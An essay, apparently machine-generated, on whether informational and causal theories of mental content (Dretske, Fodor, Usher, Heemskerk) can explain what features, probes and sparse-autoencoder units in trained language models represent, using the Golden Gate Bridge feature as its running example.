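# Informational and Causal Theories of Content for Trained Neural Networks

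## Features, content and the route from the world to a language model

Informational and causal theories of content are philosophical accounts of what makes an internal state about something. Smoke means fire because fire reliably produces smoke. On these theories, a thought or perception is likewise about whatever it reliably covaries with (when one changes, the other tends to change), or whatever lawfully causes it, under the right conditions. The standard examples involve people looking at dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits the philosopher Dennis Stampe with reviving the approach in 1977. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed its best-known versions in the 1980s.

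Language models trained on human writing are a harder case. They have no camera or microphone, and their internal states respond to words. Yet researchers have labeled some of these states "Golden Gate Bridge", "sadness" or "errors in code". Whether such labels are correct depends on what content is and whether a state can acquire it through writing.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes how the model then processes these vectors. At first, the vector for "cat" holds information only about that word. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron transforms the result. After the last layer,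 the model computes a probability for every token that might come next.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and they last only as long as the computation. Its weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the model is in use. In the first phase of training, a program gives the model the beginning of an existing text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on ratings of its answers. The first phase rewards accuracy about the world only to the extent that it helps the model predict text.

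Each layer adds its output to a running total, which engineers call the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the activation after layer $\ell$ on input $x$ as, in simplified notation,

$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \big(a_k(x) + m_k(x)\big)$$

where $h_0$ is the initial vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what attention and the perceptron contribute in layer $k$. The activation at each token is thus a point in a space of many dimensions, and one can ask how far it lies in this or that direction.

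A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction $\phi$, that responds to some recognisable kind of input. The projection $\phi^\top h(x)$ measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues warn that directions are an approximation, and that networks encode some things that no single direction captures. They also define features more strictly, requiring that a feature both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect its expression, and they treat all features as representations. For questions about content, it is safer to leave open whether a feature represents anything.

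A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein's example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Their probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the board, but it doesn't settle whether the network uses that information, since a powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves and compute the board from it.

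Anyone who trains a probe must already know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active units out of many, removes that need. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reconstruct an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a learned direction and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, which is never negative, is the strength of feature $i$. Training minimises the average of $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$. The first term punishes a bad reconstruction and the second punishes activity, so most features stay at zero on any given token.

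An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to an activation to see what it causes. Steering is an intervention that amplifies or suppresses a feature. Templeton and colleagues amplified a feature that normally responds to bugs while the model read correct code, and the model produced an error message. When they suppressed the same feature on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. A probe could not have shown that the feature affects the model's output in this way. Even so, Barez and colleagues caution that many features from sparse autoencoders may play no causal role or may be artefacts of the method.

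### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens.

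One feature that did fire is named after the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, because nearly all the passages that activate it most refer to the bridge. It also fires on pictures of the bridge and on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about it in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In each of these languages, its average activation on that sentence is higher than that of any other feature. Similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks activate it more weakly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of critical notes on the study, calls the name misleading because these weak responses are so common that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active.

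The team then steered the model by holding the feature at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. In a shorter public notice, Anthropic said more generally that turning the feature up makes the model's answers start to focus on the bridge.

Claude 3 Sonnet is an older model, from March 2024, and it was not trained only on text. The autoencoder was trained on text alone, but the model could process images, so a picture of the bridge could activate the feature. The feature's response to text still raises every question about content that a text-trained model raises. However, an argument that depends on a model with no sensory data needs a different example.

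### What a theory of content must explain

The content of a state is what the state is about, or what it represents as true, and it determines when the state is correct or mistaken. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts, such as *Golden Gate Bridge*, from propositions, such as *the Golden Gate Bridge is large*. Only propositions are true or false. So before anyone can call a feature named after a thing mistaken, they have to interpret it as a proposition, for example "this passage concerns the Golden Gate Bridge".

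The sentences a model prints have meaning by the conventions of English, much as "%" means percent because people use it that way. A reader can understand a printed sentence about the bridge whatever happened inside the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such meaning derived. Causal theories are instead meant to explain underived meaning, which a state would have even if no one interpreted it, and to do so without presupposing meaning.

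Understanding and consciousness are further questions. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a language model's internal states can connect to the world in the way content requires, but add that such states are probably not sufficient for understanding. Chalmers illustrates the difference with a thermostat, which plausibly represents the temperature but may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

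Stampe used a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy, to explain why a theory of content should appeal to causes. Resemblance cannot determine which twin the photograph is of, because it resembles both equally. Its causal history apparently can, since it is a photograph of Judy because she played the right part in producing it.

Causal theories of content also have to explain error. Certain spots indicate measles, but if the patient doesn't have measles, then the spots did not indicate measles after all, so this kind of indication can't be false. The sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well, and beliefs likewise keep their content when they are false. A theory that builds content out of indication therefore has to explain misrepresentation, in which a state has a content that is false on that occasion.

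The disjunction problem, best known from Fodor (1984), is usually illustrated with a zebra and a mule. Dretske (1970), in *Epistemic Operators*, imagined a zoo visitor who sees a zebra and has not ruled out a cleverly disguised mule; in Stine (1976) the mule is painted. Both were writing about knowledge, but the example also applies to content. Suppose that zebras cause a certain state in the visitor, and that a painted mule causes it too. The problem is to explain why the state means "zebra", so that she is mistaken about the mule, and not "zebra or painted mule", which would make her right both times. Any stray cause can be added to the content as another alternative in this way, and then no state is ever mistaken.

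The bridge feature's weak responses raise the same problem in practice. When another bridge activates it slightly, the network may have made a small mistake, or the feature's content may be broader than its name. Templeton and colleagues leave several explanations open. Activation strength might reflect confidence that the concept is present. The feature might respond most to central cases and slightly to related ones. The autoencoder might have failed to separate neighbouring features, or the label might be slightly inaccurate. More records of when the feature fires will not decide between these explanations, because they disagree about which firings count as correct.

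### From the bridge to the activation

Even a theory that dealt with painted mules would have to specify which link in the causal chain a state represents. Light from the zebra makes a pattern on the visitor's retina, and the pattern makes her neurons fire. The retinal pattern is a proximal cause of her state, and the zebra is a more distant, or distal, cause. Her state covaries with the pattern at least as closely as with the animal, yet she is thinking about an animal, not her own eye.

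Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, distinguish the distality problem from the disjunction problem. In the disjunction problem, the rival contents hold at the same moment ("zebra" against "zebra or mule"), while in the distality problem they are earlier and later links in one causal chain. Roche and Sober examined eight theories that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. Some solve the disjunction problem and some solve the distality problem, but none solves both, which casts doubt on attempts to determine content from statistics alone. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue similarly that when trained networks organise their activations in similar ways, as they often do, this does not determine what any of the activations represent. They are responding to some researchers who infer from the similarity that the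 networks are converging on the structure of reality.

The causal chain from the bridge to the bridge feature's response to text is long. People see the bridge in San Francisco, and some of them write about it; others write about it from what they have read. Some of this writing enters the training text, and training adjusts the weights. Later somebody types a prompt, the weights turn its tokens into activations, and the feature fires. The bridge thus had its influence mostly in the past, through the weights. The prompt sets the feature off today, and whoever typed it may never have been to California. For a text-trained model, then, the text is proximal and the world is distal.

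Older discussions mentioned causes of this kind only in passing. A person who is asked what kind of animal is named Fido may think of dogs when no dog is present, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the question among the causes that a theory must keep from determining the thought's content. For people this is one awkward case among several, but a text-trained model has contact with dogs only through words.

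Writers on language models disagree about how far the chain reaches. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes it to stop at the text, so that models learn patterns in human language about the world, not patterns in the world itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models trained only on text, particularly after fine-tuning on human feedback, do have the causal and historical relations to the world that content requires.

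### Four positions

Part of the dispute is over the word "representation". In *Intro to the Symposium*, which introduces a collection of papers on brains and AI, Sprevak and Fallon note how little agreement there is on what it means. There are four positions on trained networks.

If content is carried information, the bridge feature is about whatever its firing makes certain or more probable. Dretske's strict definition requires a probability of 1, given suitable background conditions. Fodor requires asymmetric dependence, meaning that other things activate the feature only because the bridge does, and not the other way round. A more demanding view denies that covariation without use is representation, so a feature that merely detects the bridge has no content until the rest of the network uses it in the right way. On the view that content is an explanatory gloss, "Golden Gate Bridge" is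 a description that a theorist adds to make the mechanism intelligible, and is not part of the mechanism.

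## The view that content is carried information

A fuel gauge is about the level of fuel in a tank, and a person can learn that level by reading it. The view that content is carried information extends this to brains and trained networks, holding that a state is about whatever it makes certain or more probable.

The view explains content without presupposing meaning, because a probability holds whether or not anyone interprets the state. It covers a neuron, a thermometer and a feature in the same terms, and requires neither consciousness nor an evolutionary history. It also fits scientific practice. Many neuroscientists follow what Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the decoder's dictum, which holds that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. Pohl and colleagues (2026) use information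 theory to state several kinds of neuroscientific claims about representation, including claims from decoding, in common terms. Trained networks suit the view even better than brains do, because a researcher can run a model on as much text as she likes, record every activation, and so measure the probabilities that the view appeals to.

### Dretske's condition

Dretske gave the strict version in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

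$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

where $k$ is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. The second clause excludes anything that was certain before the signal arrived. The role of $k$ is clearest in an example from Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*. A message that John is neither at the gym nor at the office reveals where he is to someone who knows that he must be at the gym, the office or the bar. The same message leaves anyone else guessing.

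According to Heemskerk's *How Informational Teleosemantics Works* (2024), Dretske required a probability of 1 because he thought a signal should carry as much information about $s$ as the fact itself generates. It takes one bit to settle which side of a fair coin landed up, and a signal that carries less than one bit leaves some uncertainty.

Dretske's requirement that the probability be 1 is made less severe by channel conditions, the background circumstances that one may take for granted when assessing it. A doorbell can carry the information that someone is at the door even though a broken wire might have made it ring, provided that the wiring is sound. But Scarantino points out that children also ring doorbells and run away. This is too common for its absence to count as a channel condition, so the probability of a visitor falls below 1. He argues that hardly any signal that matters to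 perception or behaviour meets the requirement, and calls this the stringency problem. Dretske's second definition made the problem worse by requiring a law of nature or logic to connect signal and fact. By 1988 he required only that there be some explanation for why the correlation persists, but the correlation still had to be perfect.

The condition also makes error impossible. A signal that occurs when $s$ is not $F$ does not carry the information that $s$ is $F$, just as spots on a patient without measles do not mean measles. A theory that identified content with carried information would therefore make every contentful state true. Dretske recognized this and tied content to the information a state carries during a learning period, so that later occurrences of the state could be false.

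### Replacing certainty with probability

Some invented numbers show how far a useful feature can be from Dretske's standard. Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on 90% of passages about the bridge and on 1% of other passages, and that 1% of all passages are about the bridge. Out of 10,000 passages, 100 are about the bridge, and the feature fires on 90 of these. It also fires on 99 of the other 9,900. The probability that a firing marks a bridge passage is therefore

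$$P(\text{bridge} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{90}{90 + 99} \approx 0.48$$

By Dretske's definition, the firing does not carry the information that the passage is about the bridge. Yet it raises the probability that the passage is about the bridge from 1% to about 48%, which makes it useful for finding such passages.

Scarantino's response is to drop certainty. On his account a signal carries information about a state of affairs when it changes the probability of that state of affairs relative to background data. He measures the change as

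$$\log_2 \frac{P(s \mid r)}{P(s)}$$

which for the bridge feature is $\log_2 47.6$, or about 5.6 bits. He separates this incremental support from overall support, which is just the probability after the signal. The bridge feature gives a great deal of the first and a middling amount of the second, since a passage that activates it is still slightly more likely to be about something else. Dretske had demanded both at once, some increase and a final value of 1. A related thesis by Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini, which The Informational Turn's *Natural Information Without Truth* sets out, compares the probability given the signal with the probability given its absence. Here that is 48% against 0.1%.

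Error now looks easy to explain. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) observe in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that misrepresentation is obviously possible if a belief has a certain content precisely when the two are positively correlated. The 99 stray firings would be examples, because the feature's content is "bridge passage" and no bridge passage is there.

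But the same firing also raises the probability of each of several other contents: that the passage mentions San Francisco, that it mentions California, engineering or fog, and that it mentions "the bridge or some other San Francisco landmark". A theory that counts all of these as contents of the feature gives no reason to call a firing on a passage about Alcatraz a mistake. Brian Skyrms, who used nearly the same logarithmic measure in 2010, accepted this plurality and represented a signal's informational content as a list of values covering all the states of the world. Scarantino likewise takes informational content to be the support that a signal gives to every state of affairs at the source. Such a list describes well what one can learn from a signal, but it is never false, because it contains only the probabilities that hold given the signal.

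Skyrms later separated content from carried information. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, discuss fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, whose females copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that approach. The flash carries the information that there is either a receptive *Photinus* or a hungry *Photuris*. If the flash also meant this, it would never be deceptive, and biologists would lose the distinction they need between honest and deceptive signals. Skyrms and Barrett suggest determining a signal's content only from contexts in which sender and receiver have a common interest. On this proposal, a cry of "wolf" still means that there is a wolf, even if people often use it to lie.

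It's hard to see how setting aside contexts of opposed interest would help with a feature. Training adjusts every layer of a network to reduce the same error, so there are no such contexts to set aside, and the feature's stray firings still count toward its content.

### Choosing the largest dependence

A second group of theories keeps probabilities but gives the content to a single winner. Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, argues that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, whatever actually caused it this time. Artiga and Sebastián (2020), in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, state his account as two conditions. A state $R_i$ represents $S_i$ when, for every alternative $j$,

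$$P(R_i \mid S_i) > P(R_i \mid S_j) \quad\text{and}\quad P(S_i \mid R_i) > P(S_i \mid R_j)$$

The first condition compares things in the world and requires that nothing else activate the state as reliably as $S_i$ does. The second compares internal states and requires that no other state be better evidence for $S_i$. Both follow from comparing logarithmic measures like Scarantino's.

The bridge feature meets the first condition if the alternative is passages on other subjects, since it fires on 90% of bridge passages and 1% of the others, even though most of its firings are on other subjects. The theory can therefore count most of a state's occurrences as errors, which is an advance on Dretske. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, makes the same point about a vulnerable animal whose danger state is usually a false alarm. He sees such errors as a normal result of sorting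 things with a noisy brain, not as a sign of malfunction.

The first condition also deals with disjunctions, because a state's activation rate for a disjunction can't exceed its highest rate for any one member. Suppose zebras activate a visitor's state 90% of the time and painted mules 60%. The rate for "zebra or painted mule" is an average of the two, weighted by how common each animal is, so it can't exceed 90%.

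Eliasmith (2005) defends a related theory. In the version that Artiga and Sebastián quote, the content of a neural response depends on whichever set of causally related events has the highest statistical dependence with that response across all stimulus conditions. Eliasmith adds that the decoders that transform the response downstream in the brain also help determine its content.

Heemskerk's theory, which he calls maxMI, uses mutual information in its full form. For an external variable $X$ and an internal variable $R$,

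$$I(X;R) = \sum_{x}\sum_{r} p(x,r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,r)}{p(x)\,p(r)}$$

This is the average, over all pairs of values, of Scarantino's measure. The content of $R$ is the item with which it shares the most mutual information. Heemskerk illustrates this with a neuron that helps people to recognise faces, and asks whether it represents the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears or the width of the mouth. One collects the probabilities, computes the three values and picks the largest. (His made-up figure for the eyes, 1.147, is too large for a neuron that is only ever on or off, which can carry at most one bit, but the procedure is clear enough.)

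His argument for the theory is that neuroscientists already assume it. One of their standard methods averages all the stimuli that made a neuron fire, and under certain statistical conditions the result is the stimulus with which the neuron shares maximal mutual information. Researchers who name a feature after the passages that activate it most strongly use a similar but less exact method, because they look mainly at the strongest activations and mutual information depends on all of them.

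How well the method works depends on which candidates it compares. With the invented figures above, the bridge feature shares about 0.05 bits of information with whether a passage is about the bridge. This is small because bridge passages are rare, so whether a passage is about the bridge has only 0.08 bits of entropy. But the input text completely determines the feature's activation, so the feature shares all of its own entropy, about 0.14 bits, with the text. No other candidate can share more, so the method selects the text itself if it is included among the candidates.

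Artiga and Sebastián argue that this difficulty affects the whole group of theories. A state normally depends most closely on its nearest causes, so these theories imply that a neuron thought to represent faces instead represents activity in an earlier part of the visual system. Eliasmith tries to avoid this by excluding any candidate that a computation inside the system links to the state. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this still leaves nearby external causes, such as light, as candidates, and wrongly excludes states that do represent other parts of the brain or body. The difficulty fits the result of Roche and Sober, who found no purely causal and probabilistic theory that solved both the disjunction problem and the distality problem.

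Very narrow contents raise a similar problem. Suppose the feature fires on 90% of bridge passages overall but on 99% of those that give the bridge's full name in the first sentence. By Usher's first condition, the feature then represents the narrower class rather than the bridge in general. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of a predator that avoids bees. Droneflies are harmless but look like bees, and if they activated the predator's internal state slightly more reliably than bees do, the state would be about droneflies. Yet the predator's avoidance makes sense only if the state is about something dangerous. Usher's treatment of false alarms concerns errors that are frequent only because their causes are common, so it doesn't cover this case.

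The second condition also has a problem, because it allows only one state to represent any given thing. Artiga and Sebastián object that brains often carry the same information twice, for example when sight and hearing both carry information about an object's path. Language models routinely duplicate information too, since each layer adds to a running total and so passes on much of what earlier layers computed. It would be odd if a state in layer 20 lost its content because a state in layer 21 was slightly better evidence of the same thing.

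Heemskerk avoids some of these results by restricting the candidates. The internal variable may have only values that later parts of the system can use, and the external variable only values that the senses can discriminate. The candidates must also suit the subsystem's function, by which he means its role in some capacity such as recognising faces. These restrictions are reasonable, but they settle much of the question before anyone computes a probability. He intends the theory for fairly low-level neural representations, not for beliefs.

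### Probes as measurements

Whatever its merits as a theory of content, the informational view explains why probes seemed so important. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make the connection exact. Let $T$ be a property of a word, such as its part of speech, and $R$ the model's activation for that word. The information that $R$ carries about $T$ is

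$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before one looks at the activation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty afterwards. Nobody knows the second quantity directly. But a probe assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and its average error (strictly, its cross-entropy) can never fall below $H(T \mid R)$. Subtracting that error from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the information, apart from errors in estimating these quantities from a finite sample. The better the probe, the closer the bound.

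Goldstein and Levinstein use such measurements to argue about representation. If a classifier can almost always determine from a system's activations alone whether a cat is present, then the activations carry mutual information with the presence of cats. Probes of this kind have succeeded on the squares of an Othello board and on grammatical number and tense. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that if representing something consists in carrying information about it, there is no special barrier to language models representing the world. They then test models against more demanding theories.

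Their evidence includes a well-known probing study from 2024, in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama-2 language models the names of places and events. Gurnee and Tegmark recorded the activation at the last token of each name and trained linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activation's entries, to predict where the place was or when the event happened. They then took names that they had kept out of the probes' training and projected the activations from layer 50 of the 70-billion-parameter model onto the probes' directions. The places formed a recognisable map of the world, and the events fell roughly into chronological order. The same directions worked for different kinds of places, such as cities and landmarks, and for differently worded prompts. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that reliably tracked spatial or temporal coordinates.

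Later methods extract more information from activations. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Shai and colleagues, also from 2024, who trained small models on sequences from a process with hidden states. The activations contained the probabilities of the hidden states given the sequence so far, in an orderly geometrical arrangement. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) trained language models, called activation oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the oracles work far outside their training data and can uncover misalignment introduced by fine-tuning. Researchers can ask an oracle any question, whereas an ordinary probe measures information about one property that they have chosen in advance.

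The place names illustrate a problem with this view. The word "Paris" already determines a latitude and longitude, setting aside places with the same name in other countries, so the information was in the prompt before the model processed it.

### The sentence already holds the information

Pimentel and colleagues turned this observation into a proof. They consider BERT, an early language model from Google, which converts a sentence $S$ into a sequence of activations. The proof assumes only that different sentences always yield different activations. This assumption is mild because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to yield exactly the same activations. (The argument does not account for the limited precision of real computers.) Under this assumption, BERT has an inverse, so one could in principle recover the sentence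 from its activations.

The other ingredient is a theorem called the data-processing inequality, according to which no processing of a variable can increase the information that it carries about something else. One application shows that the activations carry no more information about $T$ than the sentence does. A second, applied to the inverse, shows that the recovered sentence carries no more than the activations. But the recovered sentence is the sentence, so

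$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \;\ge\; I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S)$$

and all of these quantities are equal. The activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence did. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would yield insights about language and none about the activations.

They also measured how much BERT adds to a simple baseline, a fixed vector for each word that ignores its context, in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given the baseline and to 0.23 given BERT, a gain of about 4% of the original uncertainty. BERT improved on the baseline in only five of the eleven languages. In several others the measured gain was negative, which is impossible in theory and reflects the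 difficulty of training a perfect probe on limited data. In identifying the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, BERT improved on the baseline in every language, but by at most 12%.

The proof seriously weakens the view that content is carried information. It applies even to a network with random weights, as long as the network gives different sentences different activations. It also applies to properties that have nothing to do with grammar. The text determines whether it contains a prime number of letters, so the activations carry that information too, and on the simple informational view they represent it. The view was meant to identify what a network has learned to represent, but it implies that any network that gives different sentences different activations represents every property of those sentences.

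The proof concerns whole activations, whereas a feature is only one number, which is usually zero. No one could recover a passage from the bridge feature alone, so it is a substantial fact that this number carries information about the bridge and very little about most other subjects. This point is less help in defending probes, because a researcher who trains a probe searches for some function of the activation that matches the property she has in mind, and the proof guarantees that one exists whenever the text determines the property. Features from a sparse autoencoder are easier to defend, since the autoencoder finds them without being given a property to match.

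### Information for a limited reader

A more general reply is that the proof relies on Shannon's measure, which assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) compares a document with an encrypted copy. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because such a reader could break the encryption. In practice the plain version is far more useful, so decrypting the copy makes it more useful. A model may likewise do useful work on a sentence even though it adds no information in Shannon's sense.

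Hewitt and colleagues therefore use a measure that Xu and colleagues had introduced in 2020, called $\mathcal{V}$-information. One first chooses a family $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that the reader can compute. The uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after seeing $R$ is then the error of the best function in the family:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

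If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information and the proof applies. If it contains only linear functions, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to measure what each layer adds to a word's fixed, context-free vector. The older method trains one probe on the layer and another on the fixed vector, then subtracts the second result from the first. It gave 0.20 bits about part of speech for the first contextual layer of the ELMo model and 0.16 for the second, so information seemed to be fading. Hewitt and colleagues instead gave the probe both vectors together, so that a layer was not penalized for dropping what the fixed vector already supplied. This gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the apparent fading. A similar correction in a larger model, RoBERTa, showed that contextual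 information about part of speech persisted into the later layers. These findings are about the networks, and a perfect probe could not have produced them.

The main point of Gurnee and Tegmark's result also holds under the new measure. A probe that can only add up weighted numbers could work out the locations of places from Llama-2's activations, even places not used to fit it, but it could not work out the location of an unfamiliar city from the spelling of its name. Training had put the locations into a form that a very simple probe could use. Pimentel and colleagues had also called for research on "ease of extraction", so the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest.

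A theory that identifies content with usable information must also specify what the information is usable by. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid saying which family of functions is correct, and for their purposes they don't have to. But the choice makes a large difference to a theory of content, because a strong enough reader can recover almost everything. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2026) define representation as the information that can be recovered from features, whatever caused them. They could accurately reconstruct a network's inputs even after heavily perturbing its intermediate features. An activation oracle is also a strong reader, and what it extracts partly reflects its own abilities. If content is what a reader can extract, then a network acquires new contents whenever someone builds a better oracle, even though the network itself hasn't changed.

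The obvious way to avoid this is to count only information that the rest of the network can use. Its later layers have fixed weights and can compute only certain functions of an activation, so which information is usable would not depend on anyone's choice of probe. Heemskerk's restriction to values that later systems can use is a partial version of this approach. I think this is the best version of the view, but it means that carrying information is no longer enough for content.

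It also does not settle which candidate is the feature's content. Later layers can presumably use the feature's activation equally well as a sign of the bridge, of San Francisco tourism or of the words "Golden Gate". Measuring how much information they can extract about each does not determine which one a stray activation misrepresents.

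## The view that content is asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor also held that a state is about one of its causes. Theories of the largest dependence pick out that cause by comparing how strongly each candidate is linked to the state, whereas Fodor asked which links would exist without which others. In a zoo that displays mules painted as zebras, the mules might activate a visitor's zebra state more often than zebras do. But the mules activate it only because they look like zebras, and zebras would activate it even if nobody had ever painted a mule.

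Fodor published the theory in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990). *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) deals with people who have words for things they can't recognise, a situation close to that of a text-trained model.

### Fodor's conditions

Lancaster University's course notes on *Fodor* illustrate asymmetric dependence with the example of paging, which depends on naming. A hotel can page a guest only if the guest has a name, but people can have names without anyone paging them.

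Fodor applied this relation to causal laws. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a state $R$ means $X$ if:

1. it is a law that $X$s cause $R$;
2. whenever something else, $Y$, actually causes $R$, the link from $Y$ depends on the link from $X$, and the link from $X$ does not depend on the link from $Y$;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, and is not a matter of one link having come before the other.

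The second condition compares two counterfactuals. Write $X \to R$ for the law that $X$s cause $R$, and $A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} B$ for "if $A$ were the case, $B$ would be". Then the theory requires

$$\neg(X \to R) \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg(Y \to R) \quad\text{but not}\quad \neg(Y \to R) \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg(X \to R)$$

If zebras didn't activate the visitor's state, painted mules wouldn't either. But she could learn to spot the paint, and then mules would stop activating the state while zebras still did. Her state therefore means "zebra", and she is mistaken about the mule. It doesn't mean "zebra or painted mule", because the link from that mixed class also depends on the link from zebras.

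Frequency does not matter in this account of error. The bridge feature could fire mostly on passages about other subjects and still mean the bridge, provided those passages activate it only because the bridge activates it.

Hilary Putnam explains in the Gifford lecture *A Theory of Reference* that by "law" Fodor meant laws like those of geology, which are looser than the laws of physics because they hold only when other things are equal. The law that cats cause people to say "cat" is looser still. It means only that cats often have this effect, or perhaps that they have it more often than any other single kind of thing.

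Putnam also doubts that the dependence always runs in one direction. To evaluate a counterfactual, one considers the situation most like the actual one in which its if-clause is true. Suppose that pictures of cats never prompted anyone to say "cat". The most likely reason might be that most people didn't know what cats look like. In that case cats wouldn't prompt the word either, so each link would depend on the other. Putnam suggests that Fodor could avoid this problem by requiring only that cats *sometimes* prompt the word. Biologists and other specialists would still recognise cats, and their use of the word would keep the law true.

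Fodor's third condition excludes past dependence, for good reason. Food makes a dog salivate, and after Pavlov's training a bell does too, but only because food did first. If that history counted, the theory would imply that salivation means food, but salivation is not a thought and can't be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of someone who comes to apply a symbol to dogs only by observing foxes. The link to dogs would have grown out of a link to foxes, yet nobody would want the symbol to mean "fox". Fodor therefore required that breaking the fundamental link break the other links at the same moment. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, contrasts this with Dretske's account, which explains content by how a state acquired its function.

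### The links to the bridge feature

The theory can apply to the Golden Gate Bridge feature only with one adjustment. Laws relate properties, so strictly speaking no law connects a state to an individual such as a particular bridge. The nearest substitute for the bridge is the property of being the Golden Gate Bridge, which only one thing has.

Templeton and colleagues found that the feature responds to pictures of the bridge, to passages that refer to it and, weakly, to other bridges. Suppose it also responds to a description that doesn't name the bridge ("the orange suspension bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay"), to a novelist's invented bridge modelled on the real one, and to a misspelling such as "Goldne Gate Brigde". Fodor's theory then requires us to ask, for each pair of these causes, whether the feature would still respond to either one if it stopped responding to the other.

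A researcher could break a link by ablation or by retraining. Ablation disables part of a trained network, such as the attention and perceptron outputs that carry the effect of the bridge's name to the feature. Retraining means removing every passage that contains the name and training a new network on the rest. Goldstein and Levinstein describe existing ablation methods, from deactivating whole neurons to "concept erasure", which removes only the information about one concept from the activations.

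Researchers have mostly used such methods to find out what a state causes. For instance, they edited Othello-GPT's record of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. This bears on Fodor's 1975 condition that representations must have causal powers, whereas asymmetric dependence concerns what causes the state. Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against five conditions on representation, including two of Fodor's but not asymmetric dependence.

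Circuit tracing comes closer. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes work from 2025 in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how features activate one another. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a Texas feature, which made "Austin" more probable. The prompt didn't contain the word "Texas", so a description of the state had activated the feature through other features.

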